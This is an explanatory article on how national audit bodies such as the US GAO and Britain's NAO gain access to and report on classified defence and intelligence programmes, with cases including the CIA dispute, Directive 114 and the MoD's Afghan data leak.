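# How supreme audit institutions scrutinize classified and high-technology programmes

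## What is a supreme audit institution, and what does its audit establish?

A supreme audit institution is the national body, independent of the government, that audits public money and programmes and usually reports to the legislature. In the United States it is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress under the Comptroller General. In Britain it is the National Audit Office (NAO), whose head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, reports to Parliament. Nearly every country has such a body, and Rabin, Mersel and Rodas (2023), in *Auditing*, an encyclopedia entry on constitutional law, counted some 191 that provide for one in their constitutions. These offices began by checking account books, but today they also examine weapons, nuclear plants and computer systems, some of them secret and many of them hard for non-specialists to judge.

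### Courts, auditors-general and boards

In France the audit institution is a court. A royal Chamber of Accounts had power to judge the king's accounts from 1320, and in modern institutions that follow the French model, the auditors are judges who can generally issue orders and impose obligations on officials. Britain has a single auditor-general, supported by a professional staff, who reports to Parliament and can only make recommendations. Japan has a board instead of a single auditor-general, but its institution otherwise works much like the British one. In the United States, GAO has one head and serves Congress, so it is closest to the British model.

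Whatever its form, the institution is part of the state it has to check, so its independence matters. Rabin and colleagues divide that independence into control of its own budget, control of its own staff, and freedom to choose what to audit, when to audit it, and when to publish. They add that national security and foreign relations can limit what the auditors release.

American inspectors general do similar work, but each audits and investigates a single agency from inside it and reports to the agency's head as well as to Congress. GAO belongs to no agency and can follow a problem across several. It writes the auditing standards that inspectors general use, and it relies on agency audits by inspectors general and others when it audits the accounts of the whole federal government.

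### Accounts, performance and safety

Until the Second World War, state auditors mostly checked whether departments had spent money on the purposes the legislature had approved. This is the core of financial audit, which examines whether accounts are accurate and the spending in them lawful. British auditors at first had to examine every transaction. This became unrealistic as government grew, and an Act of 1921 allowed them to check a sample and rely partly on each department's own controls, according to the National Audit Office's *The early years*. The auditor's assurance then depended partly on those controls.

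Performance audit came later. It assesses whether a programme is economical, efficient and effective, which Elmer Staats, who headed GAO from 1966 to 1981, called the "three Es". The British call this kind of audit a value-for-money study. According to Graduate School USA's *Types of Governmental Auditor Assignments*, financial auditors verify information that somebody else has prepared, while performance auditors have to develop new information.

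Financial and performance audits differ from technical safety inspections. Suppose a defence ministry is buying missiles. A financial auditor checks that the payments match the contract and that the legislature approved the money. A performance auditor checks whether the missiles are arriving on time and at the agreed price, and whether the ministry saw satisfactory test results before it paid. A safety inspector takes a missile apart or fires one, and compares the results with a technical standard.

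GAO's auditors may use direct observation as evidence, and a specialist unit within GAO tests the security of agencies' systems and property. But auditors usually assess how safety is managed, by asking whether competent people ran the right test, recorded the result and acted on it. An auditor can have good evidence that they did, and the missile can still be dangerous if the engineers and the auditor shared the same mistaken idea of what the right test was.

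In Britain, section 6 of the *National Audit Act 1983* lets the Comptroller and Auditor General examine how economically, efficiently and effectively a department has used its resources, but gives no right to "question the merits of the policy objectives". "Policy" here includes any government policy that relates to the department's functions, and section 7 applies the same limit to other bodies funded mainly by public money. So if ministers decide to build a new class of submarine, the NAO can report that the boats are late, over budget and short of trained crew, but it cannot argue that Britain should not have them. The line between a policy's objectives and the means of achieving them is not always clear. A delivery date, for example, may be a management target or the policy objective itself. GAO describes its remit more broadly, as covering virtually every federal programme, activity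 and policy.

### What counts as evidence

American government auditors follow GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), usually called the Yellow Book. Its latest revision applies to performance audits begun on or after 15 December 2025. The Yellow Book's central requirement is "sufficient, appropriate evidence". GAO's *Requirements* on evidence defines both terms. Evidence is appropriate if it is relevant, valid and reliable. It is sufficient if there is enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable, which takes more than suspicion but less than proof.

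The evidence may be physical (what auditors see on a site), documentary (contracts, memoranda, databases), testimonial (interviews and questionnaires) or analytical (the auditors' own calculations). Auditors can also use information from the audited body's officials, but they must find out what those officials did to check it. This is harder in a technical programme, because the people who understand the data best are often the people whose work is being audited.

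The rule also explains why auditors sometimes write that they "could not determine" something, a phrase that frustrates many readers. Suppose that testers of the missiles found 100 faults and the ministry can produce repair orders for 60. The auditors can report that 60 faults have repair orders, but they do not have enough evidence to say whether engineers repaired the other 40, since the work may have gone ahead without paperwork. They therefore write that they could not determine the state of the 40, explain why, and perhaps recommend that the ministry keep better records. This finding neither clears nor accuses the ministry, so a minister who cites it as proof that nothing is wrong is misreading it.

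When an agency withholds records, GAO's standards likewise require auditors to disclose the limitation in their report and, where appropriate, adjust their findings to fit what they saw. Financial auditors use a more formal device, the qualified opinion, to state that part of the accounts is wrong or that they could not verify it.

### Classified material

Much of the evidence about defence programmes is classified, which means that the government restricts it by law according to the harm its release could do. An American executive order of 2009 set three levels: Confidential, where disclosure could damage national security; Secret, where the damage could be serious; and Top Secret, where it could be exceptionally grave. Britain uses Official, Secret and Top Secret. A security clearance is the government's decision, after a background check, that it can trust a person with material up to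 a given level. The person must also have a "need to know", meaning that their current work requires this particular information, and whoever holds the information generally judges whether it does. An auditor with a Top Secret clearance can therefore still be refused access. Some American programmes, called special access programmes, are restricted further, to named, approved people. Controlled unclassified information is not secret, but officials may not freely publish it.

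Security bodies tend to resist auditors even where the law supports the auditors. Alharbi, in *Auditing Sensitive Government Bodies*, writes from experience of the Saudi audit court that officials may argue that the risk of a leak outweighs the benefit of outside scrutiny. He proposes a special team of cleared auditors who would examine the confidential accounts and publish only aggregated results. This arrangement is sensible for financial audits but less promising for a fault in a particular machine, because aggregation removes the detail an outside engineer would need.

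### A performance audit from start to finish

GAO's *Agency Protocols* (2019) explains how GAO deals with the bodies it audits and gives a fairly complete description of one audit.

The work begins when Congress mandates it, a committee responsible for the subject requests it, or the Comptroller General starts it on his or her own authority. In Britain, the Comptroller and Auditor General decides whether and when to carry out value-for-money studies, and how many, according to the National Audit Office's *The Comptroller and Auditor General's powers* (2016).

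GAO then sends the agency a letter that names the subject, the source of the request, the questions and the likely sites. An entrance conference should follow within 14 days. There the two sides discuss the scope of the work, the data and officials the auditors will need, and any security clearances. GAO (2020) told Congress that the Department of Defense had difficulty meeting the 14-day target in past years.

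In the next stage, access and fieldwork, the auditors request records and normally take copies, interview officials and contractors' staff, and visit facilities. American law gives GAO broad rights to agency records, including classified ones, with exceptions, and GAO does not have to sign a non-disclosure agreement to get what the law entitles it to. After work at a field site, the team may hold a closing meeting to check that it has understood what it collected. It does not discuss conclusions at that meeting, because findings from one site may look different when compared with those from another.

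After finishing its analysis, GAO holds an exit conference with the agency to confirm that the critical facts are current, correct and complete. The auditors may discuss possible recommendations but do not provide them in writing. GAO then sends the agency a draft and generally allows 7 to 30 days for comment. It expects the agency to give a single position on each key finding, with reasons for any disagreement. GAO revises the draft where it accepts the comments, responds to the objections it rejects, and typically prints the agency's letter in an appendix. If the agency misses the deadline, GAO may issue the report without its comments.

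If the draft draws on classified or sensitive material, the agency also conducts a security review. GAO does not decide what is classified. It protects the whole draft at the level of the most secret information in it, and the agency returns a version with each part marked. If several agencies disagree, the one that originated the information decides. The audited agency therefore cannot veto the auditors' conclusions, but it has considerable influence over how much of them the public can read.

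GAO posts most reports on its website, but sometimes delays posting for up to 30 days if the member of Congress who requested the work asks it to. It gives classified reports only to people with the right clearance and a need to know, and generally publishes no more than an unclassified title.

Within 180 days of a report with recommendations, the audited agency must tell GAO and the relevant committees of Congress what it has done or plans to do. GAO checks the agency's claims against documents and keeps each recommendation in a public database until the agency has carried it out or events have made it irrelevant. Recommendations that the agency considers classified or sensitive do not appear there, so an outsider cannot easily learn whether a secret programme fixed the problem.

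These steps give the agency ample warning. GAO's criminal investigators skip the letter and both conferences because notice could lead someone to hide or destroy evidence. In an ordinary performance audit, auditors assume that even a reluctant agency will not do so.

### Recommendations without orders

Audit institutions of the British and Japanese types can advise but cannot compel, and they pass suspected crimes to prosecutors. The OECD's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* places the duty to act on recommendations with the executive, the body the auditors have criticised. This arrangement makes sense because an audit office that ordered a department to redesign a programme would later have to audit its own design.

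Pressure to act on an audit has to come from outside the audit institution, and most of it comes from legislatures. In Britain, the House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee, which dates from 1861, takes up the auditor's reports. Since the 1870s it has questioned the senior officials who answer for their departments' spending. In the United States, an agency must also send its reply to GAO's recommendations to the appropriations committees, with its first request for money after the 180-day deadline. Those committees can cut the agency's next budget or attach conditions to it. Newspaper coverage also embarrasses officials, who often fear embarrassment more than the recommendation itself.

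Follow-up on audit recommendations varies in quality. In interviews, the OECD found that it was not always systematic, with unclear responsibility for carrying out recommendations and loose timetables. Some countries have tightened the procedure. Colombian law requires an audited body to draw up an improvement plan with deadlines and report its progress. In Georgia, audited bodies file their plans and evidence in an online system that parliament can consult. Both arrangements make inaction visible, although the audited body still designs the remedy.

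GAO reported $62.7 billion in financial benefits for fiscal year 2025. This is GAO's own count, and it does not measure accidents avoided. Such results also depend heavily on open publication. When a report is classified, newspapers cannot print it, outside engineers cannot dispute it, and only the few legislators and officials who may read it can put pressure on the audited agency.

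## Which secret American programmes may the GAO examine?

On paper, GAO may examine nearly all secret American programmes. Section 716(a) of the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* obliges every federal agency to give the Comptroller General whatever information he or she requires about its "duties, powers, activities, organization, and financial transactions", and lets GAO inspect the agency's records to get it. The section makes no general exception for classified programmes or intelligence agencies. GAO must keep each record as confidential as the agency's head must, and GAO employees who leak it face the same penalties as the agency's own employees.

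In practice, GAO's access varies widely by agency. GAO has reviewed surveillance aircraft and a radar satellite that the Department of Defense was developing, and for about half a century it kept auditors inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. It stopped auditing the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1962.

Section 716(a) makes one outright exception, for unvouchered spending, which an official accounts for with a certificate instead of the usual receipts. GAO may audit some unvouchered accounts under a separate provision, but the President can exempt sensitive foreign intelligence and counterintelligence transactions. The CIA director's spending on "confidential, extraordinary, or emergency" purposes is exempt without a presidential decision. The intelligence committees of Congress may review these transactions. Testifying to Congress for GAO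 in *Central Intelligence Agency*, Hinton (2001) noted that the CIA's unvouchered account covers only part of its funding, so the exemption does not cover the whole agency.

A more important limit is that GAO, which can normally sue an agency for refusing it a record, cannot do so if the record relates to activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. GAO still has a right to such a record, as Hinton pointed out, but because it cannot enforce that right in court, its access to an intelligence programme depends on the agency's willingness to cooperate or on pressure from Congress.

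### The CIA and the NSA

GAO began auditing the CIA after the National Security Act of 1947 created the agency. At first GAO checked only vouchered spending, meaning payments with receipts. In the late 1950s it proposed to examine the efficiency, economy and effectiveness of CIA programmes as well. The CIA director agreed but restricted what the auditors could see, and in October 1959 GAO accepted his conditions. By May 1961 the Comptroller General had concluded that his staff could not review the programmes properly on those terms. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee agreed in July 1962 that GAO should withdraw if it could not get enough information. GAO then ended all its CIA audits, including the voucher checks it had carried out for more than a decade.

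Later attempts to return GAO to the CIA failed. Senator John Glenn introduced a bill in 1987 to clarify GAO's authority over the agency, but Congress did not enact it. In 1994 the CIA director tried to restrict GAO's work on intelligence programmes further, including those in the Department of Defense, and negotiations over a written agreement failed. GAO then largely stopped pressing for access. Congress was partly responsible for the gap in GAO's coverage, because almost 90 percent of GAO's staff time went on work that members of Congress had requested, and the intelligence committees generally did not request reviews of the CIA.

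By 2001 the GAO mostly approached the CIA for information it needed to audit other agencies. The CIA usually answered when the GAO asked for its view of a foreign threat. For a review of the State Department's anthrax vaccination programme, the CIA arranged a meeting within two weeks and followed up in writing. In some other audits, GAO staff could read the CIA's written assessments and take notes, but only at the CIA or another approved place.

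The CIA refused when a request looked like oversight of the agency itself. It would not give GAO basic information about the number and nature of its classified computer systems. When GAO reviewed intelligence estimates of the missile threat, the CIA would not meet the auditors to discuss how it produced the estimates. Officials at three departments told GAO that the CIA had asked them not to cooperate. Hinton said the classification of the material did not explain these refusals, since many GAO staff held the necessary clearances.

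The NSA was more open to GAO than the CIA was. Its director, Lew Allen, told a Senate committee in 1975 that GAO had kept resident auditors at the agency since 1955 and was starting a classified review of its data processing. *Statement on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*, by Senator Akaka (2006), quotes this testimony and adds that the GAO outpost still existed. According to *Intelligence Reform*, by then Comptroller General Walker (2008), the NSA also let GAO read its reports on security clearance investigations between 1998 and 2001. For a GAO audit of equal opportunity and discipline, the NSA opened its files on individual dismissals, while the CIA showed only its personnel regulations.

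The same access statute covered both agencies, except for the CIA's unvouchered account. The contrast suggests that secrecy alone does not rule out an outside auditor, but it is weaker evidence that GAO could have examined the interception of communications itself, because the reviews Allen and Walker named dealt with computers and personnel.

### The Justice Department's 1988 opinion

Since 1988, agencies that refuse GAO's requests have been able to cite a Justice Department legal opinion. The opinion arose from a GAO study of American policy towards Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama. GAO wanted to know what part information about his alleged crimes had played in policy decisions, and it sought intelligence and law enforcement files and records of internal deliberations. According to the Reagan White House (1988), officials tried to narrow the request, but GAO declined. The National Security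 Council asked the Justice Department whether it had to cooperate. The department's *Investigative Authority of the General Accounting Office* (1988), which uses GAO's former name, gave two reasons why the council did not have to.

One reason concerned GAO's power to evaluate programmes under section 717(b) of title 31, which covers "a program or activity the Government carries out under existing law". The Justice Department read "existing law" as meaning statutes and not the Constitution. It argued that "existing" suits laws that may lapse, and cited a 1970 House report that said the evaluations would help Congress judge whether programmes were meeting "the objectives of the law". Policy towards Panama rested on the President's own constitutional powers, so on this reading GAO could not evaluate it.

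GAO (1989) maintained that section 717(b) covers any government activity carried out under existing law, whether or not a particular statute created it, with "certain limited, constitutionally mandated exceptions". It took this position during a dispute over the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. Members of Congress had asked GAO to check whether agencies had responded properly to congressional requests for documents.

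The Justice Department's argument is reasonable when the President is deciding how to deal with a foreign ruler, and GAO accepted that there were constitutional exceptions. The argument is much weaker when the government is building a spy satellite or a secret computer system, because Congress must appropriate the money and a statute usually created the agency in charge or gave it its duties. The Department conceded in its opinion that the boundary would be harder to draw if GAO asked about policy under a specific law, such as one on arms sales.

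The Justice Department's other reason was a 1980 law, then section 413 of title 50, that requires the executive branch to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed about intelligence activities. The Senate had created its committee in 1976 and the House in 1977. The department concluded that Congress had meant the law to provide its only route to confidential intelligence. It relied on President Carter's description of the law as a "comprehensive system" of oversight, on statements by senators who wanted fewer committees to handle secrets, and on a Senate report according to which the law reduced the number of committees receiving certain intelligence reports from seven to two.

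In a 2006 report, GAO replied that neither section 413 nor its legislative history states that these procedures are exclusive. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, quotes this argument in its article *The Director of National Intelligence is "beyond the GAO's purview"*.

GAO has the stronger argument. The Justice Department quoted no words from section 413 that exclude GAO, and inferred the exclusion from what politicians had said about the law. A system can be comprehensive without being exclusive, and a duty to brief two committees does not stop a third from asking questions. A Congressional Research Service memo in Akaka's statement explains that the resolutions creating the intelligence committees also preserved other committees' right to review intelligence activities that directly affect their own subjects. The limit on lawsuits in section 716 also weakens the Justice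 Department's case, because Congress would hardly have needed to stop GAO from suing over foreign intelligence records if GAO had no right to see any. The reduction from seven committees to two does support the Justice Department, since it shows that Congress wanted fewer people to receive these reports, but it is far from a ban on audits.

A court is unlikely to settle the matter, because the limit on lawsuits prevents GAO from bringing the most obvious case. Agencies have used the opinion to refuse requests that had little to do with spying. In 2006 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, declined to comment on a GAO report about information sharing, saying that intelligence activities were beyond GAO's purview. Walker testified that the ODNI had also withheld the cost of security for the 2006 Winter Olympics, although GAO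 had received such figures for earlier Games.

In a letter to two senators, GAO (2010) reported that the FBI would not give it details of staff vacancies in its counterterrorism division. The FBI and the Justice Department argued that the posts were part of the national intelligence budget. Vacancies are an ordinary management matter, and GAO had long reviewed such matters at the FBI. The Department of Homeland Security also cited the 1988 opinion when it withheld standard operating procedures from a review that did not focus on intelligence activities. These cases suggest that an agency can define "intelligence" broadly enough to include much of its administration.

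### The 2010 compromise and Directive 114

By early 2010 both houses of Congress had passed versions of an intelligence bill that would have strengthened GAO's position. The White House threatened a veto. Peter Orszag, its budget director, argued that the change would "undermine the president's authority and responsibility to protect sensitive national security information" (quoted by the Center for Effective Government). GAO replied that the bills mostly confirmed powers it already had.

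Congress settled for a compromise, set out in the U.S. Code's *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States* (2021). It required the Director of National Intelligence to write a directive on GAO's access after consulting the Comptroller General. The directive had to be consistent with both GAO's access statute and the National Security Act, but the two sides disagreed about what those laws meant together, so Congress had in effect left the question to the Director. POGO objected that the arrangement gave the Director far too much authority. Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), was more hopeful and called it "a foothold" for GAO, according to emptywheel's *The Compromise Intelligence Authorization* (2010).

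The first draft did not fulfil that hope. Aftergood (2011), in *DNI Drags Heels on GAO Access to Intelligence*, reported that the draft would have denied GAO any budget or personnel information that might reveal intelligence strategy, capabilities or operations. A congressional official told him that this excluded "anything that involves money or people".

The final version was milder. ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 114, took effect on 30 June 2011. Agencies must cooperate with GAO "to the fullest extent possible" and may not refuse it categorically. They also may not withhold information solely because the national intelligence budget pays for the programme, which was the FBI's argument about its vacancies. The head of each agency decides what to release, under rules that depend on the kind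 of information:

| What GAO requests | What the agency should do under Directive 114 |
|---|---|
| Finished intelligence reports relevant to the audit, and information on running a government-wide programme | Generally provide it |
| Other information, for work outside "core" intelligence activities | Decide case by case |
| Information within the intelligence committees' remit, for an audit of "core" activities | Generally withhold it |
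| Intelligence sources and methods, and covert action | Withhold it |

"Core" activities include intelligence collection, analysis, counterintelligence operations and intelligence funding. An agency that refuses a GAO request must look for another way to meet GAO's need. If it finds none, it must give GAO a written justification and send a copy to the ODNI.

It is odd that the rule counts funding among the core activities, since auditors usually examine money first. Gene Dodaro, then Comptroller General, welcomed the presumption of cooperation but worried about the word "core". FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO* quotes his warning that agencies had previously refused GAO because they took "a very expansive view of what 'intelligence' entails". A congressional official told FAS that the directive left GAO better off, but that it was unclear by how much.

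McClanahan (2024), a harsher critic, exaggerates when he argues in *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee* that the directive leaves GAO "basically nothing" to investigate. He wants Congress to confirm GAO's powers and directs a non-profit law firm that works on secrecy. Dodaro told Congress in 2018 that GAO had been able to examine facilities and contract management in the intelligence agencies, and FAS's *GAO Oversight of Intelligence Community Contractors* (2016) describes a Senate hearing on contractors as a sign of GAO's revived role. But these are administrative subjects. If GAO suspected a technical fault in a secret system for collecting intelligence, the agency running it could probably class the whole inquiry as "core" and refuse.

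According to McClanahan, under its internal rule for applying the directive, the CIA does not give GAO information about most intelligence activities, even when an intelligence committee has asked GAO to do the work. The CIA sends the material to the committee instead, so the committee has the documents but not the auditors' analysis of them. McClanahan points out that more people at GAO hold top-level intelligence clearances than work for both intelligence committees combined.

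The Director of National Intelligence may amend the directive at any time after consulting the Comptroller General, but must send the change to Congress with any comments from GAO. No amendment is publicly known, and in April 2024 McClanahan was still criticising the 2011 wording. Dodaro told Congress in 2019 that GAO had more difficulty when a request came from outside the intelligence committees, and in 2020 that this had not changed.

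### Special access programmes

GAO has done far more in the Department of Defense, where it described its access in 2010 as good overall. It compared the capabilities, costs and schedules of 20 major airborne intelligence and surveillance programmes, and found that nearly all the systems still in development had gone over budget or fallen behind schedule. It also examined Space Radar, a satellite programme that the department was planning with the intelligence agencies. GAO doubted that the schedule was realistic or that the department could afford the programme, and the Senate intelligence committee cited these concerns to explain why it was cutting the funding.

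The department's policy was also hard to reconcile with the 1988 opinion. Its 2009 instruction on GAO requests, quoted in FAS's *DoD Should Not “Categorically” Deny GAO Access to Intelligence*, said that officials should not deny foreign intelligence information to GAO "categorically". FAS's *GAO Access to Intel Obstructed by 1988 OLC Opinion* reports that by March 2008, 73 GAO analysts held clearances for sensitive compartmented information, the category that protects intelligence sources and methods. The government would have had little reason to clear them if the law barred GAO from all intelligence.

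Special access programmes have a further barrier. FAS's *DoD Directive Allows for GAO Access to Intel Programs* reported that, under a Pentagon directive of July 2010, GAO staff needed the right clearance and the approval of the director of the department's Special Access Program Central Office. The director first had to consult the chair and the senior minority member of a congressional defence or intelligence committee. An official of the audited department therefore decided whether the auditor got access, although the consultation gave leading members of Congress a chance to object to a refusal.

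The Department of Defense's own auditors could get access more easily. A 2013 department instruction deemed employees with audit duties in these programmes to have a need to know, provided that they met the personnel requirements. The rule did not cover GAO's auditors because they are not employees of the department.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 5205.07* (2024) replaced the 2010 directive in September 2024 and gave the Central Office a place in a new structure of oversight committees. The 2010 conditions for GAO may no longer apply word for word.

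These approvals are departmental policy and do not repeal section 716. The limit on lawsuits over foreign intelligence would not automatically cover a secret aircraft or missile. GAO might therefore have a stronger legal claim to records of a secret weapon than to records of a spying operation, even if fewer people know about the weapon.

Under the same 2009 instruction, GAO would not normally see operational plans or information about possible future operations unless the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy made an exception. The department later agreed to give GAO broader access to its plans for supporting civil authorities and to change the wording. In 2025, the two sides apparently still had no satisfactory agreement on very sensitive requests. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) recommended that they develop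 mutually acceptable procedures for requests involving "highly sensitive information", and the department's Director of Administration and Management agreed.

### What the public gets to read

GAO can report secret findings to members of Congress and staff with the right clearances, because the duty of confidentiality in section 716 does not authorise anyone to withhold information from Congress. What it can publish depends on the agency's security review of the draft. The ODNI takes part in many of these reviews. Walker testified in 2008 that it returned comments and security reviews on most of GAO's draft reports where appropriate, even though GAO could not audit the ODNI's own programmes.

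When classified findings matter to the public, GAO often writes both a classified and a public version of its report. Suppose auditors find that a missile's guidance system fails in heavy rain. The classified version can give the failure rate and the conditions, while the public version might report only that the missile did not meet one of its requirements. Taxpayers could still learn from the public version that the programme was in trouble, but an outside engineer would learn little about the fault.

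Agencies can also ask GAO to leave out controlled unclassified information, such as technical details that could help an attacker. This category gives officials considerable discretion. In 2006 the Congressional Research Service described its predecessor, "sensitive but unclassified" information, as much broader than classified information and sometimes nebulous. Most of the rules that defined it did not come from statutes.

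If auditors leave out confidential or sensitive information, GAO's auditing standards require them to say so and explain why. The disclosure usually appears at the front of the report or in the description of its scope and methods. Readers can see from it that the report is incomplete, but they can rarely judge whether the missing material would change the conclusions.

Sometimes GAO never saw the material. In December 2008 it asked the Department of Defense for certain operational plans to find out how military planners allowed for their reliance on contractors, but the department refused. GAO published *Warfighter Support* in March 2010, about six months late, and stated in it that the refusal had limited its work. Even a cleared member of Congress could not learn from the full text what the withheld plans contained.

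## How do Britain and other countries audit secret spending?

British law gives the state auditor a simpler right to see documents than American law does. Section 8 of the National Audit Act 1983 entitles the Comptroller and Auditor General to any document he reasonably needs for a value-for-money study, if the body he is examining holds or controls it. He can also require whoever is responsible for the document to explain it. A 2000 Act gives him a similar right to documents that relate to a department's accounts. Section 8 makes no exception for classified papers and has no equivalent of the American rule that stops GAO from suing to obtain foreign intelligence records.

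But auditors can use a right to see documents only if they know there is something to ask for, and section 8 does not require a department to disclose that a programme exists. If a defence ministry puts the cost of a secret missile inside a general research budget, the auditors can demand the research files but may have no reason to open the ones about the missile. They depend on the department's accounting officer, the senior official who answers to Parliament for its spending, to tell them what matters.

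### The intelligence agencies' accounts

Britain's most established arrangement for auditing secret spending covers its three intelligence agencies: MI5, which works mainly at home, the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), which works abroad, and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. Together they spent about £5.2 billion in the year to March 2025, of the nearly £5.7 billion Parliament had approved, according to their joint financial statement (Security and Intelligence Agencies, 2025). Each agency prepares a full set of accounts under the same reporting manual as other departments. The Comptroller and Auditor General audits all three sets in full, but the government does not publish them.

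The chair is the only member of the Public Accounts Committee who can see the audited accounts. The chair does so through the NAO, using a procedure that ministers set under the Intelligence Services Act 1994. The Security and Intelligence Agencies wrote in their 2023–24 statement that the accounts were "shown to" the chair, and a year later that they were "made available to" the chair. This may be only a change of wording, but the newer phrase would also be accurate if the chair never opened the accounts.

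The public gets a much shorter document. It shows that the agencies spent £3.8 billion on running costs and similar items and £1.4 billion on investment, but omits the usual breakdown by budget line. The agencies also prepare the kind of spending data that other departments publish, but give it only to the Treasury and the Cabinet Office.

The auditor checks the agencies' accounts, while the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, a small group of legislators, examines their spending, administration and policy. The committee can also look at some operations in specific circumstances. This division is sensible but limited, because accurate accounts would not show that an expensive interception system worked, and a committee of politicians is poorly placed to find a technical fault that the agency has not noticed or does not mention.

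The audit also relies on the agencies' candour. In the 2024–25 statement the Cabinet Secretary, the principal accounting officer for the three agencies, declared that he knew of no relevant audit information that the NAO's auditors lacked. Such a declaration is valuable if the official can judge well what an auditor would consider relevant. An accounting officer at the Ministry of Defence (MoD) misjudged this in 2024.

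### Chevaline and Zircon

Secret spending had embarrassed the MoD before. In the 1970s, governments of both main parties developed Chevaline, an upgrade intended to get the warheads of Britain's Polaris missiles past Soviet defences. Parliament approved the money every year as part of larger defence totals, without learning what the programme cost. In January 1980 the Defence Secretary, Francis Pym, told the House of Commons that the figure was about £1 billion. The Comptroller and Auditor General had audited the defence accounts throughout, but had never reported that figure to Parliament.

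In January 1987 the journalist Duncan Campbell revealed Zircon, a planned spy satellite, in the *New Statesman*. He put its cost at about £500 million and alleged that the government had concealed it from the Public Accounts Committee. The BBC had already withdrawn his film about it, and police later searched the magazine's offices. Members of Parliament learned about Chevaline from a minister and about Zircon from Campbell, rather than from the auditor.

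### A leaked spreadsheet and a secret scheme

The most recent British case is also the best documented, because several committees investigated it and questioned officials in public. In April 2021 the government launched the Afghan Relocations and Assistance Policy (ARAP), a public scheme to resettle Afghans who had worked with British forces. The MoD ran it on spreadsheets. On 22 February 2022 an official emailed one of the spreadsheets to a few people outside government who were helping to check applicants' claims. The official meant to send about 150 names, but the file also contained hidden data on some 18,700 applicants. The Taliban, who had taken Kabul six months earlier, might have used the data to find the applicants.

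The MoD discovered the leak on 14 August 2023, after someone posted details of ten people on Facebook. It asked the High Court for an injunction, and on 1 September the court granted a super-injunction, which prohibited disclosure of the leak and of the order itself. The National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) sets out what followed. In December 2023 a Cabinet committee approved a secret scheme, the Afghanistan Response Route, for people whom the leak had put at high risk and who did not qualify under ARAP. In March 2024 the committee agreed to offer places to about 2,300 more people and 11,500 of their relatives. The first invitations went out in April. The court lifted its order on 15 July 2025, and the Defence Secretary told the House of Commons about the leak and the scheme the same day.

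Some people outside the government knew much earlier. Two journalists contacted the MoD about the leak in August 2023, but the order later prevented them from reporting it. The MoD notified the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, within the legal limit of 72 hours. Ministers briefed the Speakers of the Commons and the Lords, and John Healey, then the opposition's defence spokesman. They considered briefing the chairs of a few parliamentary committees but decided not to.

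The Comptroller and Auditor General, Gareth Davies, was not briefed either. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), he first heard of the matter when it became public in July 2025. The MoD's annual accounts normally list the data losses it has reported to the Information Commissioner. A year before the matter became public, during the audit of the 2023–24 accounts, officials told the NAO's audit director that one breach was missing from the list because it was secret. They did not tell her how many people it affected, what it had led to or what it might cost, and they said she could not share what she knew with anyone at the NAO.

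This was worse than a plain refusal, because an auditor can report a refusal to her superiors, and they can press the department or qualify their opinion on the accounts. The audit director knew that the list was incomplete but could not tell Davies, who had to sign the audit opinion. The MoD's permanent secretary, David Williams, told the committee that he would have considered briefing Davies if she had suggested it. That would have left the decision to her, but she did not know that the breach had led to a new resettlement scheme, so she had little reason to press the point.

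### Did the court order require silence?

The High Court noted in a November 2023 judgment that the super-injunction did not limit what could be said in Parliament, although the parliamentary authorities might take it into account. Parliament did not discuss the leak because ministers chose not to inform it. Healey later said, as Defence Secretary, that publicity would have increased the risk of the Taliban getting the data.

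That concern was serious, and the High Court accepted the MoD's assessment that the Taliban would be highly likely to obtain the data if the leak became widely known. But the concern justified avoiding a public debate much more than it justified keeping the matter from Davies. He audits the accounts of MI6 and GCHQ every year, so the state already trusted him with secrets at least as dangerous. Telling him would have added one person, or a handful with his staff, to a group that already included politicians and journalists.

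Williams gave other reasons in a letter to the committee, which Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary of the Ministry of Defence* (2025) summarises. He wrote that briefing Davies would have widened the circle of knowledge "without offering an opportunity for meaningful scrutiny" while the order lasted, and he feared that it would put Davies in a difficult position with Parliament. The second worry has some force, because Davies, as Comptroller and Auditor General, is an officer of the House of Commons and would have been withholding something of great interest to the committee he serves. But he is in a similar position every year with the intelligence agencies' accounts, which only the committee's chair may see.

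The argument about meaningful scrutiny is weaker, because an auditor can do much without publishing. Davies could have asked how the MoD was recording the scheme's costs, whether the accounts allowed for its future liabilities, and whether anyone had rechecked the threat. He also needed the information for his own audit work. David Fairbrother, the Treasury's senior official for accounting rules, wrote in August 2025 that the Comptroller and Auditor General must receive the information he needs for his opinion on a department's accounts, even when the public cannot see it (also summarised in Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Treasury Officer of Accounts at HM Treasury*, 2025).

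At the hearing, Williams added that the MoD had expected the order to last weeks or, at most, a few months. That expectation explains the silence in September 2023 much better than the silence in 2024, when the audit director asked about the accounts and the order had been in force for much longer. Williams conceded that, with hindsight, keeping Davies at arm's length for two years was "not sustainable".

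A confidential route to Parliament also existed. Meg Hillier, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee until the 2024 election, said that departments had often called her in to tell her something sensitive. The committee concluded that the MoD could have told both its chair and Davies in confidence, according to Beyond the Vote's *Afghanistan Response Route* (2025). Williams doubted that telling one chair was a good substitute for scrutiny. He was right, since a chair who cannot consult colleagues or call witnesses can do little with a secret. The route also has a gap when the committee has no chair, as happened for a time after the election. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who serves a ten-year term, was in post throughout.

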